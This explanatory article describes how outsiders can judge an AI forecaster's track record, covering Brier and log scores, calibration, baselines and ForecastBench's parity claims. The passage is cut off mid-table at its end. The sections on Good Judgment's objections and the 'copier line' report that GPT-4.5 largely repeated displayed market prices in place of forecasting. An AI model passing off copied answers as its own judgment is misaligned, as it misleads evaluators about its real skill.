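# How non-experts could verify a superhuman forecaster's track record before trusting it

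## What a track record is and why an outsider can check it

A forecaster is any person, group, market or AI system that assigns probabilities to future events, and its track record is the full set of its past forecasts and their outcomes. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable political and economic predictions from credentialed experts and waited to see which came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later found a small group of people with real skill and called them superforecasters, a term now used for the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments.

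AI systems have since entered the same kind of contest. An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long research process and ends with a number. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asked one from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and returned an estimate of 7% with 212 sources.

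Suppose the seller adds that this system predicts better than any human. The explanation involves rhinovirus serotypes, vaccine trials and the cost of refitting buildings with air cleaners, and a buyer who knows none of these fields cannot tell whether the argument is sound or just fluent. A specialist is less help than usual, because if the seller is right, a specialist who disagrees with the system is more likely to be wrong than the system is. The outcome is fourteen years away, but the buyer can look at how the system's earlier forecasts turned out.

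### From a question to a line in the record

Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, scored AI forecasters on 297 questions in early 2026. One was whether OpenAI would file an initial Form S-1, the registration statement a company submits before it sells shares to the public, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before March 15, 2026. Metaculus gives its own bots yes/no questions in a template with separate slots for the title, a paragraph of background, the resolution criteria and the fine print. A question resolves when someone applies the criteria, which must be set beforehand, and declares the outcome.

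A question's exact rules can determine whether a forecast counts as correct. A company can submit its registration papers confidentially, so the public may not learn of a filing for some time. The betting site Polymarket ran parallel questions with deadlines in May. Under its rules, which appear on Struct's *Will OpenAI file for an IPO by May 22 2026*, a confidential submission counts only if OpenAI confirms it, or credible reports agree on it, before the deadline. If OpenAI had filed in secret on May 10 and the news had come out in July, the question would still have resolved No, and a forecaster who had correctly predicted the filing would have lost.

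Suppose a forecaster looked at the Metaculus question on January 20 and put the probability at 8%. The horizon, the time between the forecast and the date the question resolves, was 54 days. No filing was publicly known by March 15, so the outcome was No. (Polymarket offered bets on a filing by late May, which it probably wouldn't have done if an earlier one were widely known.) The forecaster's record then gained a line listing the question, the date, the probability and the outcome.

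That line is very weak evidence by itself. If a rival had said 40%, the event still wouldn't have happened, and that one outcome can't prove either probability right or wrong, as it could a flat "it won't happen". But if a forecaster says 8% on a hundred separate questions, about eight of the events should happen. If thirty happen, the forecaster's probabilities were too low, and anyone can check this by counting.

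### How a novice can choose between experts

The buyer's problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its modern form in *Experts* (2001). Two people who both claim expertise contradict each other, and a novice, who has no opinions in the field that he trusts, must decide which to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might have: the arguments on each side, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials from other experts, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

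Arguments give a novice only limited help in judging an expert. Goldman says a novice can learn something from a debate he cannot follow, for instance if one speaker rebuts every point and the other never does. But he warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of expertise, since coaching produces them too. Harford writes that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification". Goldman's warning applies more strongly to language models, because they produce polished explanations for bad answers as easily as for good ones.

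Agreement among experts adds evidence only if the experts are at least partly independent, as Goldman shows with Bayes' rule. Suppose expert X would endorse a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. X's endorsement then multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which takes a novice from 50% to 80%. If a second expert, Y, is just as reliable and reaches the same view separately, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if Y endorses whatever X endorses, Y's endorsement multiplies the odds by 1, and the novice should stay at 80% however many more such followers agree. The same is true if Y sometimes disagrees with X, as long as Y is as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right.

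Alexander put the question about colds to a second AI forecaster, from the company Preseen, and got 8.8%, close to the 7% from FutureSearch. That is mildly reassuring, but the two systems may run on similar models and read the same web pages, so a human superforecaster's answer of 5–10% is probably better support than Preseen's. *Not So Fast*, an article by Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasters' forecasts, cites an extreme case of forecasts echoing another source, in which those from OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices its testers had shown it.

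Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. AI forecasting has interests on all sides, since the startups sell machine forecasts and Good Judgment sells human ones. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who also works with Preseen, reverses his view of a year earlier and now thinks AI is close to top human performance. A reader who knows about these interests can discount claims accordingly but still can't tell whom to believe.

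That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. Counting an expert's past successes requires knowing the right answers, and novices can sometimes learn these later without becoming experts. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can judge its truth and exoteric if anybody can, and a statement can change from one to the other. His example is the claim that Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. The claim was esoteric when he wrote, but on that day anyone outdoors in Santa Fe will be able to tell whether it is true. If someone keeps making statements that outsiders cannot judge at the time but later find correct, the outsiders can infer that this person has some way of knowing that they lack, even if they don't understand what it is.

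Goldman's argument has to be adjusted for forecasters. It relies partly on the fact that many expert answers are hard to get right by luck, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, but many forecasting questions have only two answers. Someone who flips a coin gets five of these right in a row one time in 32. Metaculus had 173 bots in its spring tournament, so about five of them could have done this with no skill. An eclipse prediction is also a flat assertion, whereas a forecaster gives a probability, which no single outcome can refute. For both reasons, a forecaster needs far more resolved questions to impress an outsider than the handful of successes an astronomer needs.

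### Why forecasting is easier to check than most expertise

Outsiders can never check most of what experts say. Only historians can judge an account of why a war began, and nobody will ever observe what the economy would have done without last year's tax cut. But a well-made forecasting question comes with a date and a rule for settling it by something anyone can look up. An AI forecaster can also provide more evidence of its skill than most experts do. Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record, and that a juror has no chance to look up the records of rival witnesses. An AI forecaster can answer hundreds of questions in a season on a public site, where its rivals answer the same ones. The winner of Metaculus's spring tournament answered 288 of the 297 questions.

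Requiring questions to resolve excludes some of the ones people most want answered. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of whether voting for a party harms the economy, which no later event can settle, because the economy may have decided the vote. Even for the question about colds, FutureSearch warned in its own answer that a real halving might be hard to demonstrate, because the United States keeps no routine count of colds across the population.

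The outsider also still depends on other people, starting with whoever chose the questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark from Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute, takes its "market questions" about real-world events from public forecasting sites. Good Judgment objects that some of these, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, need only a sports database and are nothing like the problems decision-makers bring to forecasters. An outsider can read the list, but judging whether the questions are hard or representative takes some of the expertise the outsider was trying to do without.

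Then someone has to declare the outcomes. ClearMarket, a site that sets out the rules of betting markets, lists approved "proposers" who put forward a result for the OpenAI questions on Polymarket and an "optimistic oracle" that arbitrates. The proposed result stands unless somebody disputes it. Someone also has to do the statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compared the models with human forecasts from 2024 and used a statistical extrapolation to cover the time since. The institute warns that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and few buyers could say by how much.

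The novice still has to trust other people, but this kind of trust is more manageable. Public records show whether a company filed a form by a certain date, and a skeptic can check twenty randomly chosen resolutions in an afternoon. If the data are public, any competent statistician can rerun the calculations without being good at forecasting. These checkers can be strangers to the forecaster and to each other, which gives them the independence that Goldman's calculation requires. The choice of questions is the weakest point, because whether they were well chosen is a matter of judgment that a checker can't settle with records or calculations.

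### What "superhuman" can mean

A superhuman forecaster is one that is more accurate than the best available human forecasters on the same questions, given at the same time. A percentage of correct answers can't show this by itself. Alexander points out that the significance of "it gets 85% of questions right" depends entirely on how hard the questions are, and that even 100% is unimpressive on whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

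The definition specifies "the same time" because a forecaster who answers later knows more. Several papers report that language models beat superforecasters, but their tests used questions whose outcomes were already public, and Metaculus's survey *AI forecasting in 2026* discounts these results for that reason. What counts as "the best available" is open to dispute. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench measures AI against individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. A system that beats those individuals could therefore still lose to a team.

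A forecaster can be superhuman and still be wrong often. Goldman requires an expert to hold a substantial body of true beliefs, not merely slightly fewer false ones than a badly misinformed public. The word "superhuman" implies no such minimum. On the ForecastBench index, as Harford explains it, an infallible oracle would score 100 and someone who answers 50% to every question would score 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and ordinary people score 62.8. A system that scored 72 might be the best forecaster in the world and still be closer to 50 than to 100. Scores may not go much higher, either. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans on geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is chance.

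In late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best humans on questions that resolve within months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer tournament, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Nobody had yet shown that AI forecasters were clearly better than the best humans across the board.

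### The conditions a record must meet

If a seller does claim such a lead, the record behind the claim has to meet six conditions.

- The scoring must be proper, so that a forecaster does best by stating the probability it actually holds. A count of how often it was on the right side of 50% fails, since 51% and 99% earn the same credit.
- The comparison must be fair: the same questions, at the same time, against opponents worth beating.
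- It must be long enough that luck is a poor explanation.
- It must be complete. A hundred good forecasts mean little if the forecaster made three hundred and somebody picked which to show.
- The forecasts must date from before the outcome, and an outsider must be able to confirm the date.
- The questions must be relevant to the decision at hand. A buyer who wants to know about colds in 2040 gets limited help from a record on share filings that were due within eight weeks.

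## How probability forecasts are scored

Proper scoring comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote that how to check forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people could not agree on how to measure their quality. The score he proposed is still the most common.

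### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The score of a whole record is the average over its forecasts, and lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, a record that is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and a record of only 50% forecasts scores 0.25. Brier's original formula added the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so 0.18 in an old paper may mean the same as 0.09 in a new one.

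The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69 either way. Lower is again better, though some papers leave out the minus sign, so higher is better.

### Why a proper score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If it publishes 70%, it expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The table gives the same calculation for other published probabilities and other scoring methods. Absolute error is the gap between the probability and the outcome, without squaring. Accuracy is the share of forecasts that were right, counting 50% or more as a "yes" and anything lower as a "no".

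| Published probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected absolute error | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 70% |

Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, a forecaster gets its best expected score by publishing the probability it believes. For the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster that believes b and publishes q has an expected score of b(1 − b) + (q − b)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals b.

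Scoring forecasts by absolute error rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, each percentage point it adds to its forecast reduces its error by a point seven times in ten and increases it by a point three times in ten, so its best strategy is to forecast 100%. A company that judged its forecasters this way would soon receive only forecasts of 0% or 100%, and could no longer tell a 55% chance from a near-certainty.

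*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other forecast has a worse expected score. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast on the same side of 50% earns the same credit. People who call a score "proper" usually mean strictly proper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) accepts accuracy as a sanity check on yes/no questions but never as the main measure.

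A proper score favors honesty only on average, and an exaggerated forecast will often score better on a single question. Kalshi is a prediction market, where a contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 77 cents implies a 77% chance. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, describes the run-up to a Federal Reserve meeting in July 2026, when the futures market put two-thirds odds on unchanged interest rates and Kalshi's price was as much as ten points higher. The Fed left rates unchanged, which gives Kalshi a Brier score of about 0.05 and the futures market 0.11. Hoffman calls a ten-point edge "an enormous windfall". But if the true chance was two-thirds, Kalshi's higher number would still have scored better at two out of three such meetings, even though, by the formula above, its average score would have been 0.01 worse than the futures market's in the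 long run.

### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + difficulty

To compute them, group together all the forecasts that gave the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened in the whole record. Difficulty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the questions that resolved Yes. It depends only on the questions, and it is largest when half of them resolve each way. (The technical literature calls the three parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. "Resolution" there has nothing to do with settling a question.)

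Here are three invented forecasters who answered the same twenty questions, ten of which resolved Yes.

| Forecaster | Forecasts, and how many came true | Calibration error | Discrimination | Difficulty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% ten times (8 came true); 20% ten times (2 came true) | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.165 |
| Bob | 50% twenty times (10 came true) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
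| Cam | 60% ten times (10 came true); 40% ten times (none came true) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Bob is perfectly calibrated, but Bob's forecasts are useless because they don't separate the events that happened from those that didn't. Cam is badly calibrated, since everything Cam called 60% likely happened, but Cam separated the two groups without a mistake and has the best score of the three. If the pattern held over a longer record, a client could correct for Cam's timidity by reading 60% as "almost certainly". No such correction would make Bob's forecasts useful.

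Claims about prediction markets often rest on calibration alone. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, reports on a study of about a million questions and contracts from Kalshi, Polymarket and two other platforms, in which events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. "Can't beat that," Tabarrok writes. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, finds this standard annoying because a market can meet it without being informative. If no games ended in a draw, a market that gave every sports team a 50% chance in every game would be perfectly calibrated but would reveal nothing about which team was more likely to win. Decker is right about calibration, but prediction markets also did well when Decker compared Brier scores. They consistently beat all the other forecasts in the comparison except those of other betting markets.

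An overall calibration figure can also hide errors that cancel out. If events priced at 70% happen 80% of the time in politics and 60% of the time in sports, the pooled figure can still be exactly 70%. The million-question study found systematic over- and underestimation in some "highly consequential areas", and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket depends on the subject.

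Other errors are too small to notice in a Brier score but large enough to cost money. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) mentions evidence that Kalshi's traders overvalue unlikely outcomes and undervalue heavy favorites. If contracts priced at 5 cents pay out only 2% of the time, the error adds just (0.05 − 0.02)² = 0.0009 to the Brier score on those contracts, but buyers lose 60% of their money on average.

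### One hundred cardinals

Paleka and colleagues use a papal conclave to show how a useful forecast can score poorly on calibration. The record contains 100 questions, one about each of the 100 cardinals who could become pope. A forecaster who knows nothing about the cardinals gives each a 1% chance. One in a hundred wins, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster, who follows Vatican politics, gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the other 95, and one of the five wins. The 10% forecasts came true 20% of the time and the 0.5% forecasts never did, so the second forecaster looks worse calibrated. A newspaper that wanted to prepare profiles in advance would still much prefer the second forecaster's list.

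The Brier score agrees with the newspaper:

- Know-nothing: (0.99² + 99 × 0.01²) / 100 = 0.0099
- Vatican-watcher: (0.90² + 4 × 0.10² + 95 × 0.005²) / 100 = 0.0085

In Murphy's terms, the second forecaster loses 0.0005 through calibration error and gains 0.0019 through discrimination.

The calibration test could not work with a single conclave. Five cardinals at 10% each have a 50% chance between them, but at most one can win, so the observed rate for the 10% group must be either 0% or 20%. It could match the forecast only over several conclaves. The hundred questions all depend on one event, so a record made up of such questions contains much less evidence than the number of questions suggests.

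The Vatican-watcher was also somewhat lucky. If an outsider had won, the Vatican-watcher would have scored 0.0104, worse than the know-nothing's 0.0099. If the front-runners really had a combined 50% chance, the Vatican-watcher's expected score was about 0.0095, which is better than the know-nothing's by much less than the actual result suggests.

### Why scores on different questions don't compare

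A forecaster who knows only how often a type of event happens, and always states that frequency, b, expects a score equal to the difficulty term, b(1 − b). That is 0.25 if half the events happen, 0.09 if a tenth do, 0.0475 if one in twenty do, and 0.0099 if one in a hundred do. The know-nothing's 0.0099 would be an excellent score on most other sets of questions, but here it reflects only how rare the events are. A forecaster who knows only the frequency of rare events can therefore score better than one who is skilled at predicting close elections.

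*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored Kalshi's daily prices at 0.185 on the 2024 presidential race and 0.241 on 24 House districts. The first score is based on a single outcome, and a steady price of 57 cents on Donald Trump would have produced it. The second is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Neither score is enough to judge Kalshi's forecasts, but comparing them with other forecasts of the same contests helps. Kalshi beat both poll-based models in all seven states the paper examined. In the House districts, the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192, and Kalshi did better in only four of the 24.

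Averaging scores over a mixed set of questions creates a further problem, because the hard questions count for more. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the even-odds questions, and scores (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125. Another has no skill on the rare events but lowers the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores (0.0475 + 0.15) / 2, or about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score, although the first forecaster's skill would be very valuable to an insurer. This happens because even perfect forecasts of the rare events improve the score on those questions by only 0.0475, while the second forecaster gained 0.10 on the even-odds questions.

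### Confident errors

In August 2026 Kalshi's traders gave a candidate named Hong a 95% chance of winning a Wisconsin primary, and Hong lost. One of Kalshi's founders replied that "5% is not 0%" (Fortune, 2026). That is a fair defense of one miss, but the miss still hurts the traders' record by an amount that depends on the scoring rule.

| Probability given to an event that didn't happen | Brier score | Log score |
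|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

If an event doesn't happen, the Brier score penalizes a 99.9% forecast only slightly more than a 95% forecast, while the logarithmic score penalizes it more than twice as much. Under the logarithmic score, a 100% forecast that turns out false receives an infinite penalty, which no number of later forecasts can offset.

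The two scores can therefore rank forecasters differently, even though both are proper. Suppose a hundred safety systems are tested and 99 of them work. One forecaster had given every system a 99.9% chance of working, and another had given every system 97%. The first has the better Brier score (0.0100 against 0.0103), because 99.9% is closer to the true 99%. The second has the better logarithmic score (0.065 against 0.070), because the first understated the risk of failure tenfold, while the second overstated it threefold. Someone who has to plan for failures should care more about the logarithmic score here.

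*Automated Oracle*, an essay on AI forecasters, points out that when there are few questions, a single mistake at 99% can dominate the total logarithmic score, so a cautious forecaster may move its answers toward 50% to avoid a large penalty. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together.

### Wrong resolutions

All these calculations assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% in a project that used an AI search tool to settle its questions, and note that Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial decisions. Even clear events can be hard to classify under a market's rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a market on whether Iran's supreme leader will be out of power. The rules cover his being prevented from fulfilling his duties, and the post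 asks whether that would include getting stuck in an elevator and missing a key meeting. Thousands of markets resolve every month, so some will depend on cases like this.

A wrongly recorded result most hurts the score of the forecaster who gave the true outcome the highest probability. Suppose 2% of results, chosen at random, are recorded backwards, and a forecaster knows that an event is 99.9% likely. The chance that it will be recorded as a Yes is only about 97.9%, so publishing 97.9% gives the best expected Brier and logarithmic scores. Publishing the honest 99.9% instead makes the expected Brier score about 2% worse and the expected logarithmic score over 40% worse.

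Paleka and colleagues calculate the effect on a record whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a share η of the results is wrong, a forecaster gets its best logarithmic score by keeping its forecasts between 2η/(1 + 2η) and one minus that. With 2% errors, the limits are 3.8% and 96.2%. This improves an average score of about 0.52 by less than 0.001, because few questions in such a record are nearly certain. The gain would be much larger for a record full of near-certainties.

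Errors in recording results also limit how good a forecaster's score can be. If 2% of results were recorded wrongly, a forecaster who knew the future and always said 0% or 100% would have a Brier score of 0.02 and an infinite logarithmic score.

### What "94 percent accurate" means

ForkLog's *Polymarket’s Prediction Accuracy Rated at 94% by Expert* reports that Polymarket is 94.1% accurate four hours before a market closes and about 90% accurate a month before. The figures come from a dashboard by data specialist Alex McCullough. *Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses* explains that his method counts a prediction as correct if the price was above 50 cents and the event happened. It objects that the method combines simple yes/no questions with contests among many candidates, each of whom has a separate contract.

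If twenty candidates run and none trades above 50 cents, the market is counted as right about the nineteen losers and scores 95% without having picked the winner. Both forecasters in the conclave would score 99%. CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Achieves 94% Accuracy in Predicting Events, New Research Finds* reports McCullough as saying that long-range markets look more accurate because they contain more unlikely outcomes, such as Gavin Newsom becoming president, the subject of a $54 million market.

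Other definitions of accuracy and other samples can give very different results. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes a Vanderbilt University study of 2,500 markets that ranked Polymarket the least accurate of the leading platforms it examined.

The 94% shows that four hours before the end, the price was usually on the right side of 50 cents. If the favorite in the next market trades at 55 cents and the market is well calibrated, its chance of winning is 55%, not 94%. The 94% also doesn't show that Polymarket's traders knew more than someone who bet against every long shot.

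### What "Brier score 0.08" means

Kalshi published a study in August 2026 of more than two million of its own markets. According to Hoffman, the markets scored 0.02 just before closing and around 0.09 three months earlier, "on par with" superforecasters and better than the leading AI models. For comparison, Hoffman notes that a coin flip scores 0.25.

A coin flip is too weak a benchmark for many of Kalshi's contracts. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, describes how Kalshi divides a city's possible temperatures into six contracts, such as "81°F or lower", "82–83°F" and so on up to "90°F or higher", of which exactly one pays out. Someone who knew nothing about the weather and gave each contract a one-in-six chance would score 0.14. With ten contracts, the same approach would score 0.09. Hoffman does not report what share of all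 Kalshi's contracts resolved Yes, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference between the coin flip's 0.25 and 0.09 is due to skill.

The 0.02 score is for the last moments of trading, such as on the day of an election or Fed meeting, when much of the uncertainty may already be gone. It is also so low that a 2% rate of wrong resolutions would account for all of it.

The comparison with superforecasters, which Hoffman attributes to the Forecasting Research Institute, uses scores on different questions. In the version of the institute's ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues tabulated, more than half of the 6,402 questions were about security and defense, and none came from Kalshi. The institute can adjust scores for difficulty, but a raw score of 0.09 from Kalshi has not been adjusted.

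Hoffman also reports that accuracy was highest on elections and economic indicators, which are hard to manipulate, and lower on sports. Much of that gap may exist because sports are harder to predict, since games between well-matched teams are close to even odds. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) puts the usual score of sports betting lines at 0.18–0.22 and quotes a rule of thumb that a score below 0.125 is good and one below 0.1 is great. The same thresholds cannot hold for both sports and rare disasters.

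Kalshi's prices may still be good forecasts. Crosier compared its temperature markets with public weather forecasts for the same cities and days, and the markets beat the best single public forecast in six of seven cities. That is much better evidence of skill than the 0.09, because the markets and the public forecasts were predicting the same weather.

If about 9% of the events in a record happened, someone who said 9% every time would have a Brier score of 0.08. If half of them happened, a forecaster who made every prediction with 91% confidence would have to be right 91% of the time to get the same score. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which forecaster produced it.

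## What a score has to be compared with

A baseline is another forecaster whose score on the same questions is used for comparison. A seller can make a mediocre record look impressive by choosing a baseline that is easy to beat.

### Baselines, from easy to hard

The easiest serious baseline is the base rate, the share of similar questions that resolved Yes in the past. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, about 70% of questions on the main Metaculus site resolve No. A third of the yes/no questions in the spring 2026 bot tournament resolved Yes, so someone who knew only the main site's base rate and answered 30% to every one of them would have had a Brier score of 0.22.

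A forecast of no change is often much better. One ForecastBench question was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-meter individual medley a month later. A forecaster who had never heard of her could have answered 97%, because records are rarely broken in any given month. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This baseline is useless for a share price, which will certainly move one way or the other.

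The median forecast of a crowd is harder to beat, because individual errors partly cancel out. The Metaculus crowd has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. Other crowds are weaker. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the median forecast of ordinary people had dropped from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd within a year, as language models overtook it.

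A market price is a crowd forecast from people who lose money when they are wrong. Anyone can look it up, so a buyer has little reason to pay for a forecaster that is no more accurate.

The last comparison is with the best human forecasters. Few tests include them because they are expensive to assemble. They don't always beat the market, though they did in the one round of ForecastBench they took part in.

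### Skill scores

A skill score expresses how much of the baseline's error a forecaster removed:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 100%, one that equals the baseline has 0%, and one that does worse has a negative score. Bastani and colleagues reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Against a baseline that always answers 50% and scores 0.25, the superforecasters' skill is 68% and GPT-4.5's is 60%, only 8 points apart. With the superforecasters as the baseline, GPT-4.5's skill is −25%.

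The choice of baseline matters even more for the market questions that 39 superforecasters answered in July 2024. In *The Copier Line*, a forum post with published code, Dominus (2026) calculates that they had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 questions that have resolved, while the market price scored 0.100. Their skill is 67% against a constant 50% forecast but only 17% against the market. Someone who had copied the market price would have shown 60% skill against the constant forecast without doing any forecasting.

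### How ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench publishes 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates and public data, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in the next 30 days than its recent average. The other half are "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score is the plain average of the scores on the two halves. The superforecasters' score covers 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question.

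The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, before today's AI systems existed, and the questions those systems answer now may be easier or harder. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty, using a different method for each half.

For a market question, the institute subtracts the market's Brier score on the day the forecast was due from the forecaster's score. The superforecasters' adjusted score is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173, which is negative because they did better than the market. The institute then adds back the market's average score over all the questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The sum is 0.0596, and the published Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6.

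Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together. Suppose superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new AI model later beats the old one by 0.03 on other questions. The method then rates the new model and the superforecasters as equals. If the old model had become worse by then because its knowledge was out of date, the new one would look better than it is. The institute limits this problem by excluding AI models from the calculation once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. But a comparison across two years then needs a chain of several models, and each one adds some error.

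The market adjustment has a similar weakness. It treats a lead of 0.017 over the traders of 2024 as equal to a lead of 0.017 over the traders of 2026. If traders have become more accurate, today's AI systems are better than their scores suggest.

The published index score for a fixed set of forecasts can change over time. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The newer questions were harder for the market, which raised the average the institute adds back. A reader who compared the two scores might conclude that humans had got worse at forecasting.

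### The parity report

On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Nine months earlier, Bastani and colleagues had projected this for November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning and produce the final number.

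The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters overall. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. The p-values for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers this more important than success on dataset questions, because market questions more often concern unusual events, while dataset questions suit a machine that can look up many numbers.

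Besides noting the age of the human forecasts, the institute warned that the rankings might shift as more questions resolved, and that the intervals around many scores overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. In November, Alexander cited ForecastBench without these caveats as an example of how AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance".

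### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the answer, replied a week later. It said that constantly improving AI systems had matched a fixed set of human forecasts from July 2024, made with little of the forecasters' usual teamwork and updating. The institute confirms the date of the human forecasts.

In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* said that the superforecasters had many questions to answer in little time. As far as the company could tell, about eight people answered each question, whereas even its most basic client projects use at least 16. The company also argued that AI developers can now study the templates behind the dataset questions and prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do.

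At least one condition favored the humans. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results pointed out that the human score was the median of a group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than any one member's, while the AI score came from a single model. This advantage is smaller against Cassi, which combines several models.

Good Judgment's other main objection was that nobody had examined whether the top systems of 2026 were copying market prices. ForecastBench displays the market price beside each market question, and Bastani and colleagues had found that some models just repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices, and 26 of the 122 matched them exactly. GPT-4.5 is an older model, though, and the finding doesn't cover Cassi.

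### The copier line

In August, Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score on market questions by submitting the displayed price unchanged. The institute records that price ten days before forecasts are due, so it is slightly out of date. The displayed price had an average Brier score of 0.084, against 0.077 for the price on the due date. A forecaster could therefore do a little better by looking up the current price, without using any judgment of its own.

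| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
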